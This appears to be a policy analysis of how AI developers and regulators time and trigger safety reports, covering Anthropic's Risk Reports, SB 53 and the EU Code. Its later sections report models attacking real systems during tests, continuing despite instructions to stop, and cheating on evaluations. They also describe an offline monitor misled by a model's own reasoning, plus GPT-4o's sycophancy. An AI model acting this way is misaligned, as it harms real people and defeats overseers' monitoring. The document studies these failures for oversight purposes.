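Both duties depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement, and the evidence on Model 2 could support different conclusions. Mowshowitz compares two measurements from the August report. On an index of general capability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The first result makes Model 2 look like a routine improvement, while the second might justify a separate report. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic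 reaches its conclusion, so if it studied a model for two months first, it could publish after three months and still meet the deadline.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, welcome the coverage of internal models and say that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy guarantees an outside review only if both a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that matters to the overall assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

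### Rules in California and the EU, and a report by outsiders

In addition to the report due at release, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must send these summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they communicate to the office in writing.

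This is close to what Greenblatt proposed. The major difference is that the summaries go to officials, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. Companies can therefore be franker about unreleased models, but customers and outside researchers can't check what they write or even how often they write it. The three-month schedule is also only a default, because companies can choose another "reasonable" schedule and the law doesn't define "reasonable". A company that reported once a year could argue that its assessments took that long, though this would be hard to defend if it was replacing its best model every few months.

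The EU's Code of Practice attaches its timetable to models already on the market. For its most capable models there, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, even if no particular event has called for an update. The Code makes three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and available tools or access have not changed since the last report.
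- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model for each of the risks that the company has identified.

The exceptions save companies from rewriting reports that are still accurate or soon to become less important. But testers can get better at bringing out a model's abilities even when the model stays the same, and a company that relied on the first exception could miss this unless it kept testing. The second exception depends on a launch that might be delayed. If a company skips an update because a stronger model is due in three weeks, and then pauses the launch, it should have to provide the update.

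The six-month rule will rarely matter for companies that release models quickly. A developer that replaces its best model every 73 days must already send the AI Office a new Model Report each time. The rule becomes important when releases slow down, but it applies to models on the market, and the company's strongest system may be unreleased.

Outside evaluators can also run periodic assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, and appeared on 19 May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment around companies instead of individual models, and intended to repeat it periodically whether or not anyone had released a new model. METR now recommends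 that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of internal use.

Participation was voluntary, and METR let any company leave silently before the company approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked where the assessment was going could therefore have left without readers finding out. A law requiring companies to take part would remove that option, but it would also have to specify how much access evaluators get, which METR and the companies were able to negotiate.

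GovAI researchers think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect companies to provide. If so, a company could write one full assessment and adapt it for each audience. The timetables wouldn't match exactly, but a company that reported every three months could use the same work to meet most of them.

### How fast a company-wide report ages

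Whether three or six months is too long depends on how quickly AI is improving. METR measures this with a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found in November that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the best models' time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

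| Age of the evidence | Where a delay of this length arises | Growth in the best models' time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The longest gap Anthropic allows between coverage date and publication | 1.2-fold |
| 64 days | The gap between the end of METR's assessment window and its report | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | One quarterly cycle | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | A quarterly cycle plus a 30-day gap before publication | 2.2-fold |
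| 6 months | The EU's longest interval between updates | 3.2-fold |
| 7 months | Anthropic's longest cycle plus a 30-day gap before publication | 3.8-fold |

The last row matters most to readers of Anthropic's reports. If the next report came out six months after 14 August 2026, on 14 February 2027, someone reading the August report on 13 February would be relying on evidence from seven months earlier. By this measure, the frontier would have advanced nearly fourfold in that time. Outside reviews add further delay. METR published its review of part of the August report on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date, which is long enough for time horizons to double.

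These figures, including the 1.8-fold increase in capability over three months, compare successive models. Mythos 5 itself doesn't become more capable over time, and what the August report established about it may remain true for years. The company-wide claim that the risk from all of Anthropic's models together is low goes out of date quickly, because the company keeps adding new models. A system card makes a narrower claim about one model, so a successor doesn't make it false.

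The trend is also an average. Anthropic judged that Model 2 was a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so a report could stay nearly current for months and then become far out of date in a day. A model with twice the time horizon on software tasks also isn't necessarily twice as useful to someone making a weapon, and better safeguards may offset part of any increase in risk.

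Even with these reservations, a doubling time of 3.6 months is a problem for Greenblatt's safety margin. At that rate, a six-month margin means having safeguards ready for models with more than three times the time horizon of those in the last report. Greenblatt wrote that reports would need to become more frequent if progress accelerated greatly, and six-monthly reports are now hard to defend as the only source of information.

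### A short report at release and a fuller one on a schedule

A company could publish a short report with each model release and a full report on a fixed schedule. The release report would identify the new model, give the results of the main tests for dangerous abilities, describe the safeguards that users will encounter and explain whether the conclusions of the last full report still hold. The full report would cover the whole company, including unreleased models, lapses in safeguards and the overall level of risk.

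This would ease the rush before launches, because staff could refer to the last full report for any analysis that still applied. The release report could still be long if a new model was well beyond anything in the full report, because the company would have to analyse its risks before release, much as Anthropic's first off-cycle duty requires. Open-weight developers should publish the full analysis by release in any case.

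Anthropic and California already have versions of this arrangement. Anthropic publishes system cards for new models and Risk Reports on a schedule, but it can change its own policy. California can fine a large developer that fails to send the state its summaries, but the public never sees them. A stronger rule would legally require companies to publish their scheduled reports, but let them redact details that would help attackers or reveal a product early.

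Critics could fairly object to the length of these reports. Mowshowitz puts the August Risk Report at 186 pages, and some system cards are longer. If each release report repeated the full report, readers would have to search hundreds of pages for the few that were new. Companies should therefore be allowed to cite earlier analysis if they state which parts they rely on and why those parts still apply to the new model.

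Legislators could choose the interval by deciding how far the frontier may move before readers get a new report. Suppose they want time horizons to double at most once in that time. At the current pace, the evidence could be at most 3.6 months old. If companies had a month to publish, they would have to report every 2.6 months, or about every eleven weeks, which is close to a quarterly schedule. If time horizons doubled only every seven months, Anthropic's longest permitted cycle would meet the same standard.

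Unreleased models would still need a separate deadline, since a company could start using one the day after a coverage date. Anthropic's 30 days is a reasonable period, but it should start from an event that an auditor can check. Anthropic's policy already includes a suitable one, the use of a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A company would then have to publish an analysis within 30 days of starting that work, however long it took to decide whether the model was significantly more dangerous than the last one.

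## Changes to a released model that should trigger an update

Developers change released models far more often than they publish scheduled safety reports, and most changes are too small to count as a new model. Update triggers determine which changes require the developer to revise its report. If there were no triggers, a developer could publish a report on release day and then change the model every week without updating the report until the next scheduled one.

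The process starts when someone at the company proposes a change, such as connecting the model to a web browser. Staff compare the changed system with the old one, usually by running the same tests on both, and check the difference against a threshold. A trivial difference might need only a dated log entry, a noticeable one a revised report, and a large one a full new risk assessment. For example, if the model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks without the browser and 48% with it, and the threshold for a full assessment is five percentage points, the company has to reassess the model.

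Existing and proposed rules differ on what staff measure, who sets the threshold for an update, and whether the company must finish the work before releasing the change to users.

### The five grounds in the EU Code

Measure 7.6 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

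- **A condition that the company listed in advance has come true.** The company might have written in its Model Report that its case depends on filters blocking at least 95% of dangerous requests. If a new jailbreak cuts that to 80%, the company has to revise the report.
- **The model has materially changed, or will.** The change can be in what the model is able to do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to. The Code mentions further training, additional tools and more computing power at the time of use.
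- **The model's use has materially changed, or will.** A model that its developer assessed as a chat assistant might end up running laboratory equipment.
- **A serious incident or near miss has occurred.** It can involve a similar model, so an accident at one company may oblige a competitor to revise its own report.
- **The old assessment now looks inaccurate.** Better test methods can require an update even if the model hasn't changed.

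The Code doesn't put a number on "materially", which leaves companies some room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian rules, paraphrases Measure 7.6 slightly too leniently. The Code refers to any material change in a model's use, but OpenAI refers to changes in use that "materially increase risk". OpenAI's examples also omit near misses, new tools and extra computing power. Because they are only examples, the omissions don't exempt the company, but an employee who relied on this document could overlook a reason to update a report.

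The Code is strictest about deliberate changes. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the revised report and the full risk assessment behind it before making the change available on the market. The company must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and assess the model again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

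Other updates need only come within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of the problem. This looser deadline makes sense because a company can hold back its own change until the report is ready but can't control when an accident happens. Still, a company could take four months and call that reasonable. The Code sets more specific deadlines for reporting the accident itself. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI company staff, list deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The AI Office could therefore learn of a death within days but wait months for a revised report on whether the model's risks are still acceptable.

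Even for deliberate changes, the Office may not see the revised report before users get the new version. The company must finish the report by release, but it has five business days after confirming an update to give the Office access. The grace period of up to 15 business days for new models also applies to updates. A company that confirmed its report and released the change on the same day could therefore deliver the full text as late as 20 business days (about four weeks) afterwards.

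The wording also leaves it unclear whether changes to filters and system prompts count. The duty to update the report before making a change applies to "a deliberate change to a model", and the Code covers providers of models, not of AI systems. A company that loosened a safety classifier could argue that it hadn't changed the model and could update the report afterwards. The Office would have a good reply, because under the Code's recitals, companies should consider the surrounding software when they assess risk and interpret the text in light of its purpose. Loosening a filter can also do as much harm as further training. Still, it would be simpler to name classifiers and system prompts in the rule.

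### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law never defines that phrase. Its definitions section covers twelve other terms, including "deploy", "model weight" and "property".

The statute's text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires each large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets this as a duty to define the term. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. A developer could therefore be fined for breaking a promise to publish a new report after any five-point rise on a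 hacking test, but it would be very hard to fine one that had promised to use its judgement.

OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its framework under California's SB 53, gives no criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Its conditions for updating a report apply to models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, to see whether a report needs revising. Outsiders can't predict from this text which model updates would lead to a new report under SB 53.

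Smaller developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so there is no published definition of "substantially modified" to check their reporting against.

A large developer can also change its definition. If the change is a "material modification" of its framework, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification" either. A company could loosen its definition on 1 March, release an update without a report on 2 March and publish the looser definition on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old definition still applied on 2 March. The law could avoid this dispute by stating that a new definition takes effect only after it is published.

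The state's annual review of the law is unlikely to settle the matter. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for review. Federal law could end up with the same uncertainty. Anthropic has proposed a national standard under which companies would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but its summary of the proposal doesn't define the phrase.

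It seems that a developer wouldn't have to report again after an unrelated company altered its model, because the duty arises when the developer itself deploys the modified version. Before the law passed, *More on SB 53* asked whether the developer would have to report in this case, since it might not know about the change and, if the weights were public, the person responsible could be anonymous. It proposed a one-sentence exemption, which the final law doesn't contain.

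*More on SB 53* also argues that a company that alters another company's model has no duty to report on it. A reader objected in the comments that the law counts the computing power used in the original training run, so fine-tuning a frontier model might make someone a frontier developer. The statute's wording supports *More on SB 53*, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If that is right, neither company has to report on the altered model. This gap matters most for open-weight models.

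### Thresholds based on training compute

The EU partly closes the same gap with an indicative threshold for computing power. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Measure 7.6, not this threshold, governs when the original developer must update its own report.

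One third of the original training compute is a high threshold. If the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the modifying company would cross the threshold at about 6.7 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals might take 10²⁴ operations, which is 0.5% of the original amount and about 1/67 of the threshold.

SB 53's compute threshold only determines whether a model is a frontier model. There is no second threshold for a frontier model to cross with more training, so the threshold can't be used to tell whether the latest version is "substantially modified".

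Compute thresholds are useful because a company can estimate the number before it starts work and can't lower it by preparing for a test. But they measure the effort behind a change rather than its effect. As Abraham and Bucknall observe, the Commission's guidance leaves out many changes to the system around the model, such as a new system prompt or a looser filter, which need no training. Longer reasoning doesn't count either, because the extra computing power is used when the model is run. Conversely, a long training run to teach a model Icelandic could cross a compute threshold without making the model more dangerous.

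European officials can still ask about changes below the threshold. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission warns that companies that don't follow the Code may get more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's life. Meta, for one, declined to sign the Code.

### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace phrases such as "material change" with a system of three triggers, each of which starts a different duty.

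| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability that the model previously lacked | Carry out a full re-evaluation and possibly reconsider the model's legal classification |
| Behavioural drift | A large enough shift in the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
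| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval system, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed period |

A tester might measure drift by sending the same 5,000 ordinary prompts to the system every week. Software would convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the new answers as a group with those from a reference date. The tester could also track simpler measures, such as how often the system follows a requested format. Drift shows that the system's behavior has changed, not necessarily that it has become more dangerous, which is a good reason to attach a lighter duty to it.

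The component trigger is the easiest of the three to apply and the hardest to dispute, because a company knows when it has edited a system prompt and needs no test to find out. However, the list of components leaves out the model's weights, so a company could retrain a model and log nothing if its test results stayed within the thresholds. Adding weights to the list would fix this with almost no extra work.

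Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, and they expect regulators and companies to negotiate the figures. Until someone settles those numbers, a company can't use the capability and drift triggers to decide whether a particular update needs a report.

### The GPT-4o update under each rule

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, and users soon found that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt and then, on 28 April, began restoring the earlier version. It later explained that it had changed the model's training, partly by using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its launch checks had not specifically tested for sycophancy.

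Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code was in force at the time. The table assumes that they were and that they covered GPT-4o, though OpenAI hasn't published the computing power used to train it.

| Rule | Would the update have triggered it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Only if the flattery undermined OpenAI's case on a systemic risk | A full assessment and a finished report before 25 April |
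| SB 53 | Depends on OpenAI's own definition of "substantially modified" | A transparency report by 25 April |
| The Commission's one-third threshold | No, because OpenAI was modifying its own model | None |
| Capability trigger | Probably not, unless refusals or dangerous abilities also changed | None, or a full re-evaluation |
| Drift trigger | Very likely | Updated documentation |
| Component trigger | Not for the retraining, but yes for the emergency change to the system prompt | A log entry |

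The EU result is the least certain. Further training had changed how the model tended to behave, which fits the Code's examples well. But the Code covers systemic risks, and the nearest is harmful manipulation. OpenAI's current framework defines that as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. A model that flatters people because they reward flattery doesn't fit this description easily. The framework also says that companies may handle manipulation better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand, so OpenAI might well have concluded in good faith that it didn't need a new report.

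A report under California's SB 53 might not have helped much either. Its risk summaries concern catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could have published an accurate summary without mentioning flattery.

The drift trigger fits the case best, since the problem appeared in ordinary conversations. Yet it would have required only a documentation update, which the provider could have completed after release. If OpenAI had measured drift before launch, it might have seen that the model's everyday answers had shifted and asked why. A stricter rule would therefore require the provider to test for drift and have staff explain any large shift before release.

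### How small changes add up

A series of small updates can add up to a large change in a model without any one of them triggering a report. Suppose a rule requires a report whenever an update raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by more than five points. If a company makes ten updates that each raise the score by 1.5 points, it never has to report, even though the score has risen by 15 points.

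A company should compare each updated version of a model with the last version it reported on. If *s*ₙ is the score after update *n* and *s*ᵣ is the score of the last reported version, the company must report when *s*ₙ − *s*ᵣ is more than 5. If the rule used *s*ₙ₋₁, the score of the version just before the update, instead of *s*ᵣ, several small increases could add up to more than 5 without requiring a report.

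In the example, the total rises to 1.5, 3 and 4.5 points over the first three updates and reaches 6 with the fourth, which triggers a report. The company then counts from the new version, so the eighth update triggers another. After the tenth, the model is only 3 points above the version in the latest report. The company has written two reports instead of ten. If it finished each report before releasing the update that triggered it, no published score was more than 4.5 points out of date.

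SB 53 should specify which earlier version a company must compare a modified model with, but it doesn't. A developer that releases many versions under one name, as DeepSeek did with ten releases of deepseek-chat, could compare each release only with its predecessor and decide every time that the modification wasn't substantial. The EU Code is better because Measure 7.6 refers to the justification in the existing report, which ten small changes together can undermine as thoroughly as one large change.

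Random variation can make an unchanged model appear to have changed. On a test with 200 questions, a model that gets about half right has a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 5. A five-point threshold would give a false alarm, up or down, in almost a third of comparisons between identical models. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.6 points and false alarms become rare, so a regulator that wants a small threshold has to require a large test.

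An average can also hide a change. If a model gains 12 points on a hacking test and loses 2 on each of five other tests, its average across the six rises by only a third of a point, so each dangerous ability needs its own threshold.

### Cost, security fixes and tuning to the test

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed triggers because they would raise providers' costs, expose them to more audits and take away some of their flexibility. Fully assessing every change would take prohibitively long. A company that made one change a week and spent 20 business days evaluating each would need more than four years of evaluation time for every year of changes.

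Most changes shouldn't need a full assessment. Under a tiered system, a company that made 52 changes would log each one and write full assessments only for the few that crossed a capability threshold. Measuring change from the last reported version also makes the number of reports depend on how much the model has changed rather than on the number of updates.

Abraham and Bucknall add that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The comparison shows that such rules can work in technical industries, but not how much they would cost AI developers, who usually change their products more often than drug companies do.

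The more serious objection is that reporting rules could delay security fixes. If a company discovers a jailbreak on Friday and has a better filter ready by Saturday, nobody benefits from making it finish a report first. The EU Code mostly avoids this problem, since a stricter filter wouldn't normally undermine the case that a model's risks are acceptable. Retraining the model to refuse more requests is harder to classify, because it can have side effects. SB 53 has no exception for emergencies, so a fix that counted as a substantial modification would need a report by the time it was deployed.

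A good rule would let companies release urgent fixes immediately, provided they log them the same day and complete any report within a fixed period, perhaps 15 business days. To prevent abuse, it should cover only changes that add restrictions or restore an earlier version that already has a report. Such a rule would have let OpenAI reverse the GPT-4o update without delay.

Companies may also worry that a detailed log would help attackers find weak points. A workable approach already exists in SB 53, which lets developers redact the documents it requires to protect cybersecurity or public safety. Developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

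A provider can also tune its model to fixed tests. It could train the model to refuse every request in the official safety tests while the model became more willing to answer similar requests that weren't included. This can happen unintentionally, because staff who judge each update by the same tests will tend to keep the updates that do well on them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, though they concede that this would only reduce the problem. They would also give legal protection to outsiders who benchmark models in good faith, since providers' terms of service can forbid benchmarking.

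However, changing the tests makes it harder to track how small changes add up. If this month's testers use different questions from those in the last report, the two scores aren't comparable. Testers would also have to run the new questions on the last reported version, so the company would need to keep that version working for as long as it served as the baseline.

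## Addenda when new evidence changes a risk estimate

A developer can also learn that its report was wrong about a model it hasn't changed. Testers may find a better way to bring out the model's abilities, or the model may do something the report gave no reason to expect. A rule that compares each version with an earlier one doesn't cover these cases, because there is no new version to compare.

The existing rules cover this case unevenly. The EU Code requires an update when an old assessment looks inaccurate, but California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report only when the model is new or substantially modified. Anthropic's duties between scheduled Risk Reports are triggered by a more capable or riskier model, so new evidence about a model it has already analysed doesn't clearly trigger them.

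An addendum suits these cases because most of the original report is usually still correct. The developer can describe what has changed in a few pages instead of rewriting a 200-page report.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A capability score earned without cheating is a lower bound on what a model can do, since a poor prompt, a missing tool or a tester who stops too early can make the model fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Better elicitation can later reveal ability that the model already had at release.

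Cheating is the main exception, since a model that finds the answer file hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to remove such cases before they can treat a score as a lower bound.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate how much ability a release-day test could miss. It reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and agent software, and converted the gain from each into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved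 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe the models of that time and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

More recent work has focused on how long testers let a model keep trying. In early 2026, UK AISI and the company Irregular found that evaluators need to let recent models use many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to understand what those models can do in cybersecurity. By July, UK AISI had shown that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. A developer that tested under a low cap may therefore have to revise its report even if no one has invented a new technique.

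Outsiders can often use the same improvements, since anyone with access to a model can write agent software for it or let it run for longer. The model had the ability on release day, but the risk grew when people learned how to bring it out, and outsiders may have learned this before the developer did.

### A worked example with a 30% threshold

Suppose a model solves 36 of 200 hacking tasks at release, or 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 23%. The developer's policy treats 30% as a level of concern, so the developer reports that the model is comfortably below that level. Four months later, with a new agent setup, the same model solves 68 of the 200 tasks, or 34%, with an interval of about 27% to 41%.

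The first interval didn't contain 34%, although nobody had changed the model. The interval accounted only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for the chance that a different setup would do much better. Another 200 similar tasks with the same setup would probably have given a similar score. Readers who took 23% as the most the model could do misunderstood the interval, and publishing it without a warning would have encouraged that mistake.

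Whether the developer must now publish an addendum depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. One possible rule requires an addendum only when the whole interval lies above 30%. The new interval starts at 27%, so the developer would not have to publish one. An early-warning rule would require an addendum once the top of the interval reaches 30%, which it has.

| | Clear-crossing rule | Early-warning rule |
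|---|---|---|
| Tasks out of 200 that trigger an addendum | 74 (37%) | 49 (24.5%) |
| Does a score of 34% trigger one? | No | Yes |
| Chance of triggering if the true rate is 34% | About 21% | Over 99% |
| Chance of triggering if the true rate is 25% | Almost none | About 60% |
| Chance of triggering if the true rate is 18% | Almost none | About 1% |

The clear-crossing rule would miss this model about four times in five. It also gives developers an incentive to run small tests. To show a clear crossing with a score of 34%, the developer would have to run about 540 tasks. With only 50 tasks, the model could score 42% without triggering the rule.

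A drawback of the early-warning rule is that it produces false alarms. A model with a true rate of 25% is below the threshold, yet the developer would have to write an addendum more often than not. That seems acceptable if the addendum is short and says only that the model may be near the threshold. Requiring the developer to withdraw the model after every alarm would be much harder to justify.

Regulators could therefore use both rules for different duties. The developer would have to publish and run more tests after an early warning, and apply the safeguards its policy requires above 30% after a clear crossing. A developer should still be free to add protections sooner, and with a best estimate of 34% it probably should.

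Testers who try many setups and report the best one tend to overstate the gain, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. They can check for this by running the best setup on new tasks. But the jump from 18% to 34% is more than three times its standard error, so the developer should not wait for that check before revising its claim that the model is comfortably below the threshold.

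### When later evidence rescues a conclusion

New evidence can also support an old estimate. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR began its outside review on 6 March and published it on 8 May.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes that survey on several points. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who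 put it at zero.

Five people at first gave other answers. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, since a model that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI development enormously.

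METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after release: its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in March about Anthropic's separate sabotage report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

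Anthropic's conclusion about research automation was probably right, then, but the published evidence didn't establish it. When a developer publishes an addendum confirming an estimate, it should acknowledge any such gap in the original evidence. It should also say which of the old arguments it still relies on and which it has replaced. Otherwise readers will think the original survey was more reliable than it was. And evidence from May can't show that the February release decision was well founded at the time.

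How much a period without reported problems should lower a risk estimate depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed a problem. Suppose that evaluators give a 10% chance that a model can automate a field of research. If they think there was an 80% chance that such an ability would have become public by now, the lack of reports lowers their estimate to about 2%. If they think that chance was only 20%, their estimate falls to about 8%.

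Such evidence can look weaker later, as it did for Opus 4.6. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a cybersecurity test in January, before METR wrote either review. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the break-in involved an early version in testing. But there were "no known incidents" partly because nobody had searched the right records.

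Developers have an interest in lowering risk estimates, so addenda that lower an estimate need more scrutiny than addenda that raise one. If a model has already demonstrated an ability, a lower score on a second test shouldn't overturn that finding unless the first result came from cheating or a faulty test. Stronger safeguards can justify a lower estimate, and so can evidence that an ability is less useful to criminals than the developer feared. An outside evaluator should check either claim before the developer uses it to justify removing a protection.

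### What happened after the incidents of summer 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how reassessment works when no rule requires it. In both, Claude models acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests whose intended targets were simulated or fictional. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in Anthropic's tests, while UK AISI had deliberately enabled it in its own.

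| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | UK AISI detects unusual data transfers during one of its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three other incidents, which it found in its own records |
| 4 August | UK AISI discloses its incident |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its Risk Report, with a coverage date of 15 July |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a reassessment of its incidents and adds a fourth |
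| 23 October | UK AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the UK AISI incident |

Anthropic promised to update *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) if any details changed. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that explanation. Anthropic now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

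The scan behind the July disclosure covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set of relevant ones. After finding the fourth incident among these, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic's reassessment covered the models' behaviour, their training and the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the danger, since the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises designed to teach a model its limits. It now considers leaving them out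 a mistake.

One result bears directly on the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. The report described an offline monitor, which reviews models' actions after the fact. When Anthropic ran part of this monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as having no real stakes. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

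The overall estimate may still be right, since Anthropic's other monitors caught the behaviour reliably and the company found no attempt to hide evidence. But someone who reads only the August report will trust the offline monitor too much. Under its policy, Anthropic generally reports changes to safeguards in the next Risk Report, which could appear as late as 14 February 2027, 158 days after the September reassessment.

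It is unclear whether Anthropic amended the original system cards. The September assessment concludes that the behaviour in the incidents was more serious than anything in those cards. Its summary of the company's response lists new pre-release tests, better monitoring and stricter requirements for testing partners, but no amended card. Anthropic also said that it was setting up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing findings about its models that are not in the system cards. If that process includes a notice on the affected card, it will amount to a system of addenda. Otherwise, readers of the card will have to find the later post themselves.

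The UK AISI incident took longer to analyse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to know how much alignment failures had contributed to the incident. Alignment here means how reliably the model acts as intended and respects its limits.

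Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the most serious episode in simulation for the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that a real person was involved. Mythos 5 continued in every run, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. When the summary also included an explicit instruction to stop, the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

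The investigators found the same gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One company's incident therefore produced evidence about a competitor's models. If a rule covered only the model in the original incident, OpenAI would have no reason to check whether its own reports needed an addendum.

Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Developers should apply the same standard to addenda. If they could dismiss any result in which the model mentioned a simulation, they could dismiss most of this summer's evidence.

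### What an addendum should contain

An addendum should let someone who has read the original report correct their view of the model without reading anything else. In the hacking example, it could look like this:

| Item | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact version that the testers used, and whether customers can still use it |
| New evidence | A new agent setup solved 68 of 200 tasks; who ran the test, when, and with what computing budget |
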